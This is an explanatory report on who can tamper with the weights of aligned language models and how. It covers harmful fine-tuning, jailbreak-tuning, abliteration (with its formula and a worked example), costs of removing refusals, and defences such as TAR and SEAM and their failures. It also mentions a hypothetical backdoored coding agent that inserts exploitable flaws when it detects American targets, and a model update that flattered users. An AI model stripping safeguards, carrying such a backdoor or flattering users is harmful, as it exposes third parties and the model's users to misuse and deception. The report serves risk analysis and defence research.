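# Who can tamper with the weights of aligned AI models

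## What weight tampering is and how to describe an adversary

Weight tampering means changing an AI model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds, against its developer's wishes. People do it to remove safeguards, add skills the developer left out, or plant behaviour that serves their own ends. The change lasts for as long as anyone runs the altered model. In jailbreaking, a user instead finds a prompt that gets the model to do what it was trained to refuse, which leaves the weights unchanged.

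### Weights, alignment training and the safeguards outside

A language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field written with advice from nominees of more than thirty countries, describes how developers set these weights. During pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and each time it makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make such mistakes less likely. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but little tendency to be helpful or to withhold anything.

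That disposition comes from a second stage of training. Developers show the base model examples of good answers, then reward outputs that human raters like and penalise those they dislike. This slightly changes the same weights that store the model's knowledge of chemistry and grammar, rather than adding a separate set of rules. A model that then follows instructions, refuses harmful requests and otherwise behaves as its developer intends is called *aligned*. Any further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples is called fine-tuning, and it can remove refusals as well as instil them.

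Researchers can check that a model's refusals are stored in its weights by copying those weights into another model. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) did this with two pairs of models, each model having around seven or eight billion weights. The models in a pair had the same architecture, but only one had gone through safety training (in one case on about 15,000 harmful requests, a third of them jailbreaks). For each of three benchmarks, they selected 30 harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and its twin answered. In the first pair, copying only the weights of the feed-forward layers, which process each word position separately, made the twin refuse 19, 17 and 27 of the 30 prompts. Copying only the attention weights, which carry information between words, produced 5, 2 and 10 refusals. Results for the second pair were less consistent,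 with 21, 4 and 17 refusals from the feed-forward weights. Copying weights could also make a model too cautious, and the first twin began to refuse 11 of 30 harmless prompts. The samples and models are small, but the basic result is hard to dispute, because the refusals appeared after weights were copied, without any added filter or changed instruction.

The effect of alignment training on those numbers is less settled. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that three base models with no alignment training already refused between 16 and 48 per cent of the harmful queries in one test set. In each model, a search algorithm identified a group of neurons, holding under one per cent of the model's parameters, that could produce refusals by itself. With that group switched off, the models refused almost nothing, and their compliance with harmful requests on a second test set rose from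 33–48 per cent to 88–91 per cent. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons had far less effect. The team then put one of the models through alignment training and repeated the search at successive snapshots. The overlap between one snapshot's group and the next fell from 98 per cent at the start to 78 per cent after twenty snapshots.

So alignment training seems to strengthen and rearrange a weak tendency left by pre-training. When Yu and colleagues ran independent searches on the same snapshot of a model, the groups they found shared only 26 per cent of their parts, which suggests that the model has several mechanisms for refusal rather than one. But disabling a very small part of a model removed nearly all its refusals, which matters more to an adversary.

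Developers also build external safeguards, meaning protections outside the weights: filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs, monitoring of how customers use it, and bans on accounts that misuse it. Bengio and colleagues therefore distinguish the model from the system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and other software. A harmful request to a system may fail because the model refuses it or, if the model complies, because a filter blocks the answer.

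The two protections fail under different conditions. An external safeguard works only while the developer's machines stand between the user and the weights. A developer can publish a filter along with a downloadable model, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that users with access to the model can trivially disable it. They can run the model without it. The refusals in the weights are part of every copy, so they are the last protection a copied model has, and tampering removes them. Conversely, a model whose refusals have been removed may still sit behind working filters if its provider runs it.

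### Four levels of access

What an adversary can do to a model depends first on which of four levels of access they have to its weights.

Most people can only send prompts, through a chat application or an API. Every attack at this level is black-box prompting, in which the attacker works only with text and leaves the weights unchanged. The provider sees each request and can close the attacker's account.

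Some providers also offer fine-tuning services, in which the customer supplies training examples and the provider trains a version of the model on them. The weights never leave the provider's servers, so the customer changes them without seeing them. The provider can inspect the data, test the resulting model and keep its filters running.

Anyone who holds a copy of a model's weights can change the model without going through the provider. They can retrain it on anything or edit the weights directly. One such edit, abliteration, leaves the model unable to represent the internal direction associated with refusal. The developer has no way to take the copy back. Casper and colleagues illustrate this by contrasting two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers, and reverted to the earlier version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users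 excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download) with more than three million downloads a month.

Someone who obtains a copy of a model's weights also avoids the cost of training it and pays only to run it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American policy research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens (roughly 750 words).

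The last level is the ability to alter the copy that other people use, such as the developer's master copy, the files on a company's server, or a popular version on a download site. Bengio and colleagues describe seven release options, from fully closed to fully open. None corresponds to this ability, because the options cover what developers grant to the public and no developer grants this. Some employees have it because their work requires it. An outsider might gain it by breaking in and replacing the genuine weights with altered ones, which Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, call a model swap. Outsiders can also influence a shared model by planting text on public websites in the hope that a developer will train on it, but they cannot tell whether the text will survive the developer's filters or have the intended effect.

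### Private copies and shared copies

The highest of these levels does not necessarily include the ones below it. Millions of people hold copies of open-weight models but have no power over anyone else's copy. This matters because adversaries tamper for two different purposes.

An adversary who tampers with a private copy, meaning one that only they use, does so to misuse it themselves. For example, an offender downloads an open image generator, trains it further and uses it to produce child sexual abuse material. The offender needs only a copy of the model to do this. Casper and colleagues report that modified open models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of this kind. The people harmed are third parties who may never have used an AI model, and everyone else's copy of the generator works as before.

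Tampering with a shared copy of a model, meaning one that other people rely on, endangers those people. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a case set in 2028 in which Chinese intelligence operatives corrupt a widely used coding agent. The agent writes sound code until it detects an American software environment, and then it adds subtle flaws that the operatives can exploit. Banks, defence contractors and government agencies install the code, and nobody notices for nine months. The operatives have to change the version their targets use, because changing a copy on their own computers would not affect those targets.

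In information security terms, stealing weights breaches their confidentiality, while altering a shared copy breaches their integrity. Tampering with a private copy of an open model breaches neither, which is partly why it is so hard to police. A private copy becomes a shared one once an adversary uploads the altered model and presents it as the original. A model openly advertised as having no refusals is harder to classify, because many people may use it, but it does what they expect and does not work against them.

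### The adversary profile

"Malicious actor" is too vague a description to support any judgement about risk, and developers' own documents are often little better. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, collected every description of an adversary in the safety policies of twelve AI developers, looking at weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. One company, Magic, specifies someone with the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing power. Others write of "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining the terms, and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no adversary in either field. Zhang also notes that major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have largely published nothing of the kind, although they have the least control over their models after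 release.

Zhang's remedy is to rate adversaries on six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field in which they mean to do harm, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. All six measure capacity, which is not enough to describe a tamperer, since a capable group may not want to alter a model or may have no way to reach it. Banerjee and Aarne also cover motives, routes of access and the consequences of being caught. A usable profile of a tamperer draws on both accounts and has five parts.

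- **Goal.** Does the adversary want a model for their own misuse, or do they want to corrupt one that others use? Banerjee and Aarne leave cybercriminals off their list of leading threats to integrity because sabotaging a model pays poorly beside ransomware or theft. The same criminals could be serious candidates for stealing one.
- **Access.** Which of the four levels does the adversary have, and did they get it legitimately or by breaking in?
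- **Skill.** This covers machine learning and, where the goal requires it, knowledge of the subject. Someone who can remove a model's refusals may still be unable to tell whether its answer about virology is correct.
- **Computing power and money.** The need depends heavily on the model. Small ones run on a laptop, whereas RAND put the weights of frontier models, the most capable of their time, at terabytes, and running or retraining something that large takes a server or a rented cluster.
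- **Exposure to detection.** Who might notice, and what would follow? A person working offline on a downloaded model has almost nobody watching. An employee who alters a model at work risks prosecution, and a state risks sanctions or retaliation.

### RAND's five operational capacities

RAND developed a common scale for attackers' skill, money and time in consultation with experts from government, industry and the AI companies. It sorts attacking operations into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. The figures below follow the definitions reproduced in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

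| Class | Typical operation | Staff | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access to the target |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own attack infrastructure, no access |
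| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million; insiders have far less | Major attack infrastructure but no access; insiders start with significant access |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, state resources such as legal cover |
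| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access built up over decades |

Each class describes a single operation, not an organisation. When an experienced hacker attacks many targets at random, the operation counts as OC1. An operation by a capable hacking group counts as OC2 if it is untargeted or of lower priority. The leading states can each mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. RAND treats the boundaries between classes as thresholds on a continuum, and each class includes the capacities of those below it.

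RAND made these classes to describe theft, and this report borrows them for tampering. The 2024 study covers only stealing, copying or mimicking weights and explicitly excludes their integrity. The classes have also been used beyond weight theft before. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply them to the theft of research know-how, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses the first three to model criminals who misuse AI, from a lone email fraudster at OC1 to a ransomware gang at OC3. Banerjee and Aarne found no framework equivalent to RAND's for integrity.

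RAND's OC classes are an imperfect fit for weight tampering. An amateur with $1,000 can download an open-weight model without attacking anyone, so for open models the class is a poor guide to who can get the weights. RAND's budgets cover the attack itself, but not the chips needed to retrain a stolen model afterwards. OC3 is the most problematic class. RAND put insiders and crime syndicates together because defending against them takes a comparable investment, but their abilities differ. A syndicate that has only copied the files cannot change the master copy, while an engineer with the right permission can. A description of an adversary should therefore give their access as well as their OC number.

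People gain access to the weights of aligned models in several ways. Some download open-weight models and alter them. Customers of fine-tuning services change open or closed models through the data they submit. Some people steal closed weights, and others obtain leaked ones. Insiders, and outsiders who break into a developer's systems, can alter a model before its public release. Organisations that run a closed model on hardware they control (on-premise deployment) have physical access to its weights. Some people distribute altered models to users who believe they are getting the original.

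## How safeguards are removed or behaviour changed through the weights

People change a model's weights either by training the model further or by editing the numbers directly. Both methods can remove refusals cheaply. Giving a model a dangerous skill that it lacks is much harder, and OpenAI had mixed results when it tried this on one of its own open models in 2025.

### Harmful fine-tuning

In harmful fine-tuning, an adversary trains a finished model on examples of compliance with requests that it would normally refuse. For each example, training adjusts the weights to make the compliant answer a little more likely. The model then also complies with requests that were not among the examples, just as the developer's own alignment training carries over to new requests. The adversary need not know the answers to the questions they plan to ask, because pre-trained models already hold a good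 deal of harmful knowledge, as *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) points out, and adversaries often fine-tune them only to get past the refusals.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight, and it takes several times as much memory as running the model. Most people who adapt large models therefore use a method that needs less memory, called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). It leaves each large matrix of weights W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, so the model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it holds 16 million weights. If B is 4,000 by 10 and A is 10 by 4,000, together they hold 80,000 numbers, or 0.5% as many. LoRA is limited in the kinds of change it can make, but removing refusals does not seem to need a complicated change.

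Fine-tuning a model requires either a copy of its weights or an account with a fine-tuning service. It has been cheap from the start. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), a commentary on how AI models respond to requests from terrorists, cites two results from 2023. Qi and colleagues removed the safety behaviour of a commercial model with ten examples and a few dollars of paid fine-tuning. Lermen and colleagues used LoRA on a single graphics card to cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to about one per cent, for less than $200.

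Removing safeguards from newer and far larger models has not cost much more. In April 2026, researchers from several institutions evaluated Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*, they found that an expert could cut the model's refusals on standard tests from 100 to 5 per cent with under $500 of computing and about ten hours of work. An amateur on RAND's OC1 budget of $1,000 could afford that computing, but the evaluation relied on an expert, and running a model this large still requires a server.

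### Nine attacks on 21 open models

The early demonstrations each covered only one or two models, so other models might have been more resistant. Fine-tuning is also sensitive to its settings. Poor settings can leave refusals intact or ruin the model, so an attack may fail only because the attacker chose them badly.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) dealt with both problems by attacking many models and searching for good settings each time. It tested 21 open-weight models of 0.6 to 8 billion weights from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, including five versions of one Llama model that other researchers had hardened against attack. It used nine attacks, which did not include abliteration. Eight of them fine-tune the weights. Two train on harmful examples, one by full fine-tuning and one by LoRA, and another trains on harmful examples in French. Three more use "jailbreak-tuning",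 which attaches a fixed jailbreak phrase to every harmful example. Two train on harmless text. The ninth attack alters the numerical form of the prompt inside the model instead of the weights.

For each pairing of a model with a fine-tuning attack, the team made 40 attempts, using a search program to choose each new combination of settings based on earlier results. They scored the altered models' answers to harmful prompts from 0 to 1, giving higher scores to answers that complied and were specific and convincing. They discarded any attempt that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by more than a tenth, and reported the most harmful of the rest.

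At least one attack succeeded against each of the 21 models. The worst score was above 0.74 for every model, and between 0.86 and 0.90 for undefended models of 7 to 8 billion weights. LoRA averaged 0.81 and full fine-tuning 0.82, so LoRA was almost as effective even though it takes less compute. The most damaging attack was a form of jailbreak-tuning that presents harmful requests as educational. It averaged 0.84 and scored highest on 14 of the models.

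It is harder to say which models held up best. A Llama model hardened with a defence called TAR had a worst score of about 0.76, or 0.12 below its undefended counterpart. But TAR itself had badly weakened the model, which scored 0.18 on the ability test before any attack, against about 0.45 for the undefended one. Among the undefended models, the Qwen3 versions that had gone through post-training (the stage that includes alignment) held up slightly better than their base versions. Across the malicious attacks, the 4-billion-weight one averaged 0.76 and its base version 0.84. In the Llama family, the base versions held up better, apparently because the instruction-trained models refused about as often as the base models after the attack but wrote better answers when they complied.

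The smallest models also scored low, but their low scores are less reassuring. After tampering, a Qwen3 base model with 0.6 billion weights refused about as often as one with 8 billion. It averaged 0.76, compared with 0.84 for the larger model, because its harmful answers were vaguer and less convincing.

The ten per cent limit on lost ability matters a lot when interpreting these scores. Without it, the most harmful attempt at full fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's score on the ability test from 59 per cent to 18. An adversary who checks only whether the model complies could easily end up with one that complies with every request but is of little use. Hossain and colleagues chose a reasonable ability test. When scores on it fell by a tenth or more, scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and coding usually fell by as much. But scores on a test of biology research skills did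 not rise and fall with it, so the limit is a poor guide to whether a tampered model could still help in a laboratory.

Larger models are not clearly safer. In a short trial with fewer attempts and far fewer training examples, LoRA brought Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93 and Qwen3-32B to 0.86, compared with 0.83 and 0.81 for the 8-billion-weight models from the same families. Under jailbreak-tuning, the two Qwen models scored almost the same.

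*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the field and reran representative attacks under common conditions. The attacks' success depended heavily on the model and did not rise steadily with its size. Some weight-editing attacks that had worked on older models were much less effective on recent ones. One technique for carrying a planted backdoor from one language into another had reportedly worked almost perfectly on larger models, but it failed completely in the new tests, on models with 1 to 4 billion weights.

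Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, reached a similar view of size by another route. Most evaluations test a model before and after an attack. These two researchers also tested it at regular intervals in between, because a model that holds out for most of the training is harder to tamper with than one that gives way at once. At each point t they multiplied a safety score by a capability score, and the area under the resulting curve was their measure of tamper resistance:

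TRI = ∫ Safety(t) · Capability(t) dt

Multiplying the scores means a model cannot do well by becoming useless. Of the eleven models compared, Microsoft's small Phi-3-Mini came first with 0.358, ahead of every 8-billion-weight model. Qwen3's 1.7-billion-weight version scored 0.334, better than both the 0.6-billion (0.277) and the 4-billion version (0.284). However, the safety score is the share of biosecurity questions a model gets wrong, so a model that never learned much biology looks resistant from the start. The ranking therefore measures hazardous knowledge more than refusals.

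### Losing refusals by accident

People can also weaken a model's refusals without meaning to. Suppose a company fine-tunes an open model on its customer correspondence, which contains thousands of helpful replies and perhaps no refusals. Training changes whichever weights make such replies more likely, and nothing in the examples protects the weights on which refusals depend. Yu and colleagues switched off nearly all refusals by disabling under one per cent of a model. A small change to those weights could therefore plausibly weaken refusals noticeably, although their experiment did not test this.

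Fine-tuning on entirely harmless examples can compromise the alignment of instruction-trained models, as Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 and Li and colleagues confirmed in 2026. Hossain and colleagues measured the effect by fine-tuning on ordinary passages from books. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the two attacks that used harmless data reached an average score of 0.35, while the malicious ones averaged 0.85. The 0.35 probably overstates the damage a company would usually do by accident, because it comes from the most harmful of 40 attempts for each attack. A company would choose settings to suit its own task and would have no reason to look for the ones that most damage safety.

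Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, but harmful data works much better, so harmless data is a poor choice for someone who holds the weights and wants to remove refusals. It is more useful to customers of fine-tuning services, whose providers may inspect the data they upload. Developers can also weaken refusals by accident when they fine-tune on harmless data, and then release the model.

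### Abliteration

Abliteration changes a model's weights by arithmetic, without further training. As a language model processes a prompt, it passes a long list of numbers from layer to layer, and each layer adds its output to those numbers. The list can be pictured as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in this space largely controls refusal. When they removed the part of the arrow lying along that direction, models complied with harmful requests they normally refused.

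An estimate of the direction comes from averaging the model's internal numbers over harmful prompts, averaging them again over harmless prompts and subtracting one average from the other. Scaled to a length of one, the difference is the refusal direction r. Arditi and colleagues could suppress it while the model was running. Abliteration makes the change permanent by altering the matrices through which a layer writes its contribution:

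W′ = W(I − αrrᵀ)

Here W is the original matrix and W′ is the edited one. I is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged, and rrᵀ picks out the part of a vector along r. The number α sets how much of that part to subtract.

A model with two internal numbers can show the effect. Let r = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and let the rows of W be (1, −1) and (1, 2). For the input (1, 1), the output is the sum of the two rows, (2, 1). Its component along r, which represents the signal to refuse, is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.

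With α = 1, the rows of W′ are (1.12, −0.84) and (−0.32, 0.24). The same input now gives (0.8, −0.6), whose component along r is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. The component at right angles to r is still 1. Both rows of W′ are at right angles to r, so no input can make this matrix produce the refusal signal. A smaller α only weakens the signal (α = 0.5 leaves a component of 1), and a larger one reverses it (α = 1.5 gives −1). Too strong an edit can make the model's output incoherent.

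A real model has thousands of dimensions, and removing one leaves nearly everything else unchanged. The edit requires direct access to the weights, which customers of a fine-tuning service do not have. It takes far less computation than training, because the adversary only has to run the model on some prompts and then do the arithmetic.

Kuo and colleagues tested abliteration on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has refusal training but no special protection against tampering. They compared it with prefilling, which begins the model's answer with compliant text and leaves the weights unchanged. The table shows the attack success rate on three standard sets of harmful requests, measured as the share of requests that the model answered.

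| Test set | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% | 20% | 85% | 86% |
| AdvBench | 5% | 10% | 97% | 99% |
| HarmBench | 7% | 11% | 97% | 98% |

The abliteration figures are higher than someone using a single edited model should expect. A request counted as answered if any of up to 96 edited versions of the model complied, with one version for each combination of layer and strength. An adversary could work this way, but they would have to put each question to dozens of models and sort through the replies.

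Kuo and colleagues published results with fewer attempts only for two versions of the model hardened against fine-tuning, one with SEAM and one with TAR, and not for the ordinary model. Against the SEAM version, the full search of 96 edits succeeded on 73 per cent of the BeaverTails requests. One random edit succeeded on 4 per cent, and 20 random edits on 39 per cent. Testing the edits on a separate set of requests and keeping the best was more efficient, with one edit reaching 58 per cent and ten reaching 70. This selection is not always reliable. On HarmBench, the top-ranked edit reached only 8 per cent, while the top five together reached 90. The TAR version resisted much better on BeaverTails, where ten selected edits reached 15 per cent and the full search 26. But on the other two test sets, random edits succeeded more often against it than against the SEAM version. If the ordinary model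 behaves like the SEAM version, a handful of well-chosen edits would succeed nearly as often as all 96, but nobody has shown this directly.

Safeguards also weakened in other models, to different degrees. Among models of 1 to 2 billion weights, the success rate on BeaverTails rose from 6 to 93 per cent for Gemma, from 15 to 68 for Llama and from 30 to 70 for Qwen. For Llama, the rate reached 68 per cent at 1 billion weights, 59 at 3 billion and 85 at 8 billion, again with no steady trend by size.

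The edit reduced the 8-billion-weight Llama's general ability very little. With one edited version handling every request, its score on a general knowledge test fell from 68 to 67 per cent, and its score for following harmless instructions rose slightly. Kuo and colleagues also compared abliteration with harmful fine-tuning on this model, using a different program to judge the answers, and recorded success rates of 99 per cent for abliteration and 77 per cent for fine-tuning. The comparison is unfair to fine-tuning, because most of the examples in that attack were harmless, and an adversary with the weights could use only harmful ones.

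Refusal probably depends on more than a single direction in a model's activations. Kuo and colleagues studied an abliterated model with a billion weights and could still tell harmful prompts from harmless ones by its activations before it began to answer. As the model answered harmful requests, its activations drifted towards those for harmless requests. But they drifted in the same way for several other harmful requests that the model still refused. This fits the evidence from Yu and colleagues that a model has several mechanisms for refusal.

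There is less evidence for the largest models. *Guardrails Under Test* describes the results of abliteration at that scale as uncertain, often with some loss of performance, though it reports that someone has carried out targeted removal on Kimi K2, which has about a trillion weights. The same commentary presents a pilot test of 27 models on requests for help with terrorism. The two models whose safety training had already been deliberately removed complied with 89 and 100 per cent of the requests.

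### Adding a skill the model lacks

Removing refusals gives an adversary access only to what the model could already do. If the model cannot find a fault in a laboratory procedure or break into a network, it still won't be able to afterwards, though it will be more likely to try. An adversary who wants new capabilities has to train the model further, which takes suitable examples, more computing power and enough knowledge of the subject to tell whether the training has worked.

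OpenAI tested how far this could go before it released gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) acted as an adversary with strong technical skills, good training software and a seven-figure computing budget in dollars. That is at least the whole budget of an OC3 operation on RAND's scale. They assumed the adversary could not build such a model from scratch but could train an existing one much further.

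The researchers first removed the model's refusals using reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training reinforces the ones that earn a reward. They rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and refusals fell to nearly zero with no drop in scores on general tests. They then trained one version on specialist biology questions, with a web browser to search for information. They trained another in hacking on 264 "capture-the-flag" challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

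They compared the results with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had judged that o3 was below "High" capability, its term for a model that could, among other things, give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

In biology, the training raised scores on several tests, partly because the model had stopped refusing. On one set of long questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused them all, while the altered model beat the human expert baseline. On internal tests, the altered model scored one point higher than o3 on practical laboratory know-how and lower on everything else. It was worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though the team had trained it specifically on that task. In outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit,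 it performed about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser.

The hacking version barely improved. Its gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and o3 matched or beat it on every test. In simulated networks that require a chain of steps, every model scored zero unless it received hints. The browser helped with only 4 per cent of the tasks. Most failures happened because the model misjudged its time, handled its tools badly or gave up on promising approaches, rather than because it lacked security knowledge. The team estimated that the model would need 367 tries at each professional challenge to solve three-quarters of them. That might suit someone searching public code for flaws, but it would put off an intruder trying to stay unnoticed.

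Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities of open models but would not advance them much. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and found that the model did not reach High capability in either field.

The evidence for this is good, but it comes from the company that wanted to release the model. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. METR thought OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six urgent ones. METR's main remaining complaint was that OpenAI said it had set thresholds for High capability in biology in advance but would not disclose them, so outsiders cannot check how close the model came. The review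 also left out adversaries with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and then publishes the result.

The study probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what was already available, because the team did not fine-tune the rival open models. It may also have understated how far someone with better data could get, because its training data was fairly small, its tools were basic, and the team did not try restoring the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out before the original training.

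Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, found that fine-tuning could close about 40 per cent of the gap between an open model and an unrestricted frontier model on dangerous chemistry tasks. The open model had already lost its refusals before this fine-tuning, so the improvement reflects greater skill, not fewer refusals.

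Adversaries may not need to teach a model new skills if they can wait for a more capable one. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, published preliminary tests of Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before the company released the weights. Forkast reports that the model completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. A year earlier, OpenAI's specially trained model had failed every simulated network when it had no hints. OpenAI used different simulations, so the results are not directly comparable, but Kimi K3 could sometimes complete a long attack without any malicious fine-tuning. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so an adversary would have few refusals to remove for this purpose.

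## Training models to resist tampering

Ordinary alignment training adjusts a model to behave well at release but does not prepare it for further training by someone else. Researchers have tried two ways to address this. Methods such as TAR and SEAM alter a finished model so that later harmful training fails or backfires. Data filtering keeps dangerous material out of pre-training so that an adversary has less to recover. Filtering has the best results so far, but only for specialist knowledge, and an adversary can get around it by supplying the missing material.

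### TAR

TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) makes simulated fine-tuning attacks part of the developer's own training. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) began with a model that already had a basic safeguard. They simulated an attack by fine-tuning it on harmful material for 64 steps (each step updates the weights once, based on a small batch of examples). They then measured how dangerous the attacked model was, worked out which change to its weights would have made it less dangerous, and applied that change to the weights from before the attack. In the main experiments, they repeated this cycle 750 times, with a new simulated attack each time.

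The training looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ₁ · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over different kinds of attack. L_TR penalizes the model for being dangerous after the attack. L_retain penalizes the unattacked model for getting worse at ordinary text or drifting from its original internal activity. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two penalties.

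The choice of tamper-resistance loss, L_TR, strongly affected how long the defense lasted during an attack. Maximizing the adversary's training error disrupted only the first few steps, after which the error fell quickly. For dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues instead rewarded the attacked model for spreading its predictions evenly over the possible next words. This defense eventually lasted through the whole simulated attack.

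TAR's developers tested it on an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model using WMDP, a set of expert-level multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Random guessing scores 25 per cent. On the biosecurity questions, the undefended model scored 70.5 per cent. The TAR model averaged 35.2 per cent after 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long, while models with four other defences rose back to between 61 and 66 per cent. TAR also lowered the model's score on general-knowledge questions outside the protected field from 67 to 55 per cent.

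TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, the TAR model answered 64 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 73 per cent for the ordinary model. Its conversation score had already fallen from 8.1 to 6.3 before any attack.

Even the stronger result, on knowledge, proved fragile. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) reran three of the original attacks on the released biosecurity model, using the original code and running each attack five times with different random seeds. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and the third brought the score back to about 45 per cent. In the reruns, the best of the five attempts passed 60 per cent for all three attacks. An adversary can keep the best attempt, so a defence that holds on average may still fail in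 practice.

Qi and colleagues also found why some attacks had failed. TAR made the first few updates of an attack enormous, which probably broke the model before it could learn anything. Attacks that began with smaller updates worked reliably. The hazardous knowledge also largely returned after training on text that contained none of it, which could not have happened if TAR had removed it. With an earlier version of the model, putting the questions in Llama's usual chat format raised the score from near chance to above 45 per cent.

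### SEAM

SEAM lets the harmful training go ahead but makes it ruin the model. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Model*, describe this as a trap. In fine-tuning, the gradient shows how the error would change with each weight, and each step moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error. SEAM compares the gradient for harmful answers, g_harm, with the gradient for useful ones, g_use, and trains the model to make them point in opposite directions. In the notation of Kuo and colleagues, slightly simplified, the full loss is

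L(θ) = cos(g_harm, g_use) − log L_harm + λ · L_refuse

The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions, so minimising it pushes them apart. L_harm is the model's error on harmful answers. The second term raises that error in advance, so that the adversary needs more steps and does more damage along the way. The last term trains the model on refusals, which also helps it stay useful.

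A model with two weights shows how the trap works. Suppose the gradient of its error is g_harm = (2, 1) on harmful tasks and g_use = (−2, −1) on useful tasks. An adversary who takes one gradient descent step on the harmful tasks, with a step size of 0.1, lowers the error on them by about 0.1 × (2 × 2 + 1 × 1) = 0.5. The same step raises the error on useful tasks by about 0.5.

Wang, Zhu and Wang report that attempts to misalign a SEAM model substantially degrade its general performance. In a less encouraging independent test, Kuo and colleagues fine-tuned defended versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful. The SEAM version then gave harmful answers to 73 per cent of requests, the TAR version to 50 per cent and the undefended model to 77 per cent. These figures do not measure whether the answers were competent, so SEAM may have degraded the model in ways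 the test missed. Kuo and colleagues also trained SEAM on the dataset that TAR uses, which may not have suited SEAM.

### Abliteration and the ART remedy

Both methods prepare a model to withstand further training, but abliteration involves no training. In tests by Kuo and colleagues, abliteration still succeeded on 73 per cent of BeaverTails requests against SEAM and 26 per cent against TAR. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues more generally that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete measure of tamper resistance.

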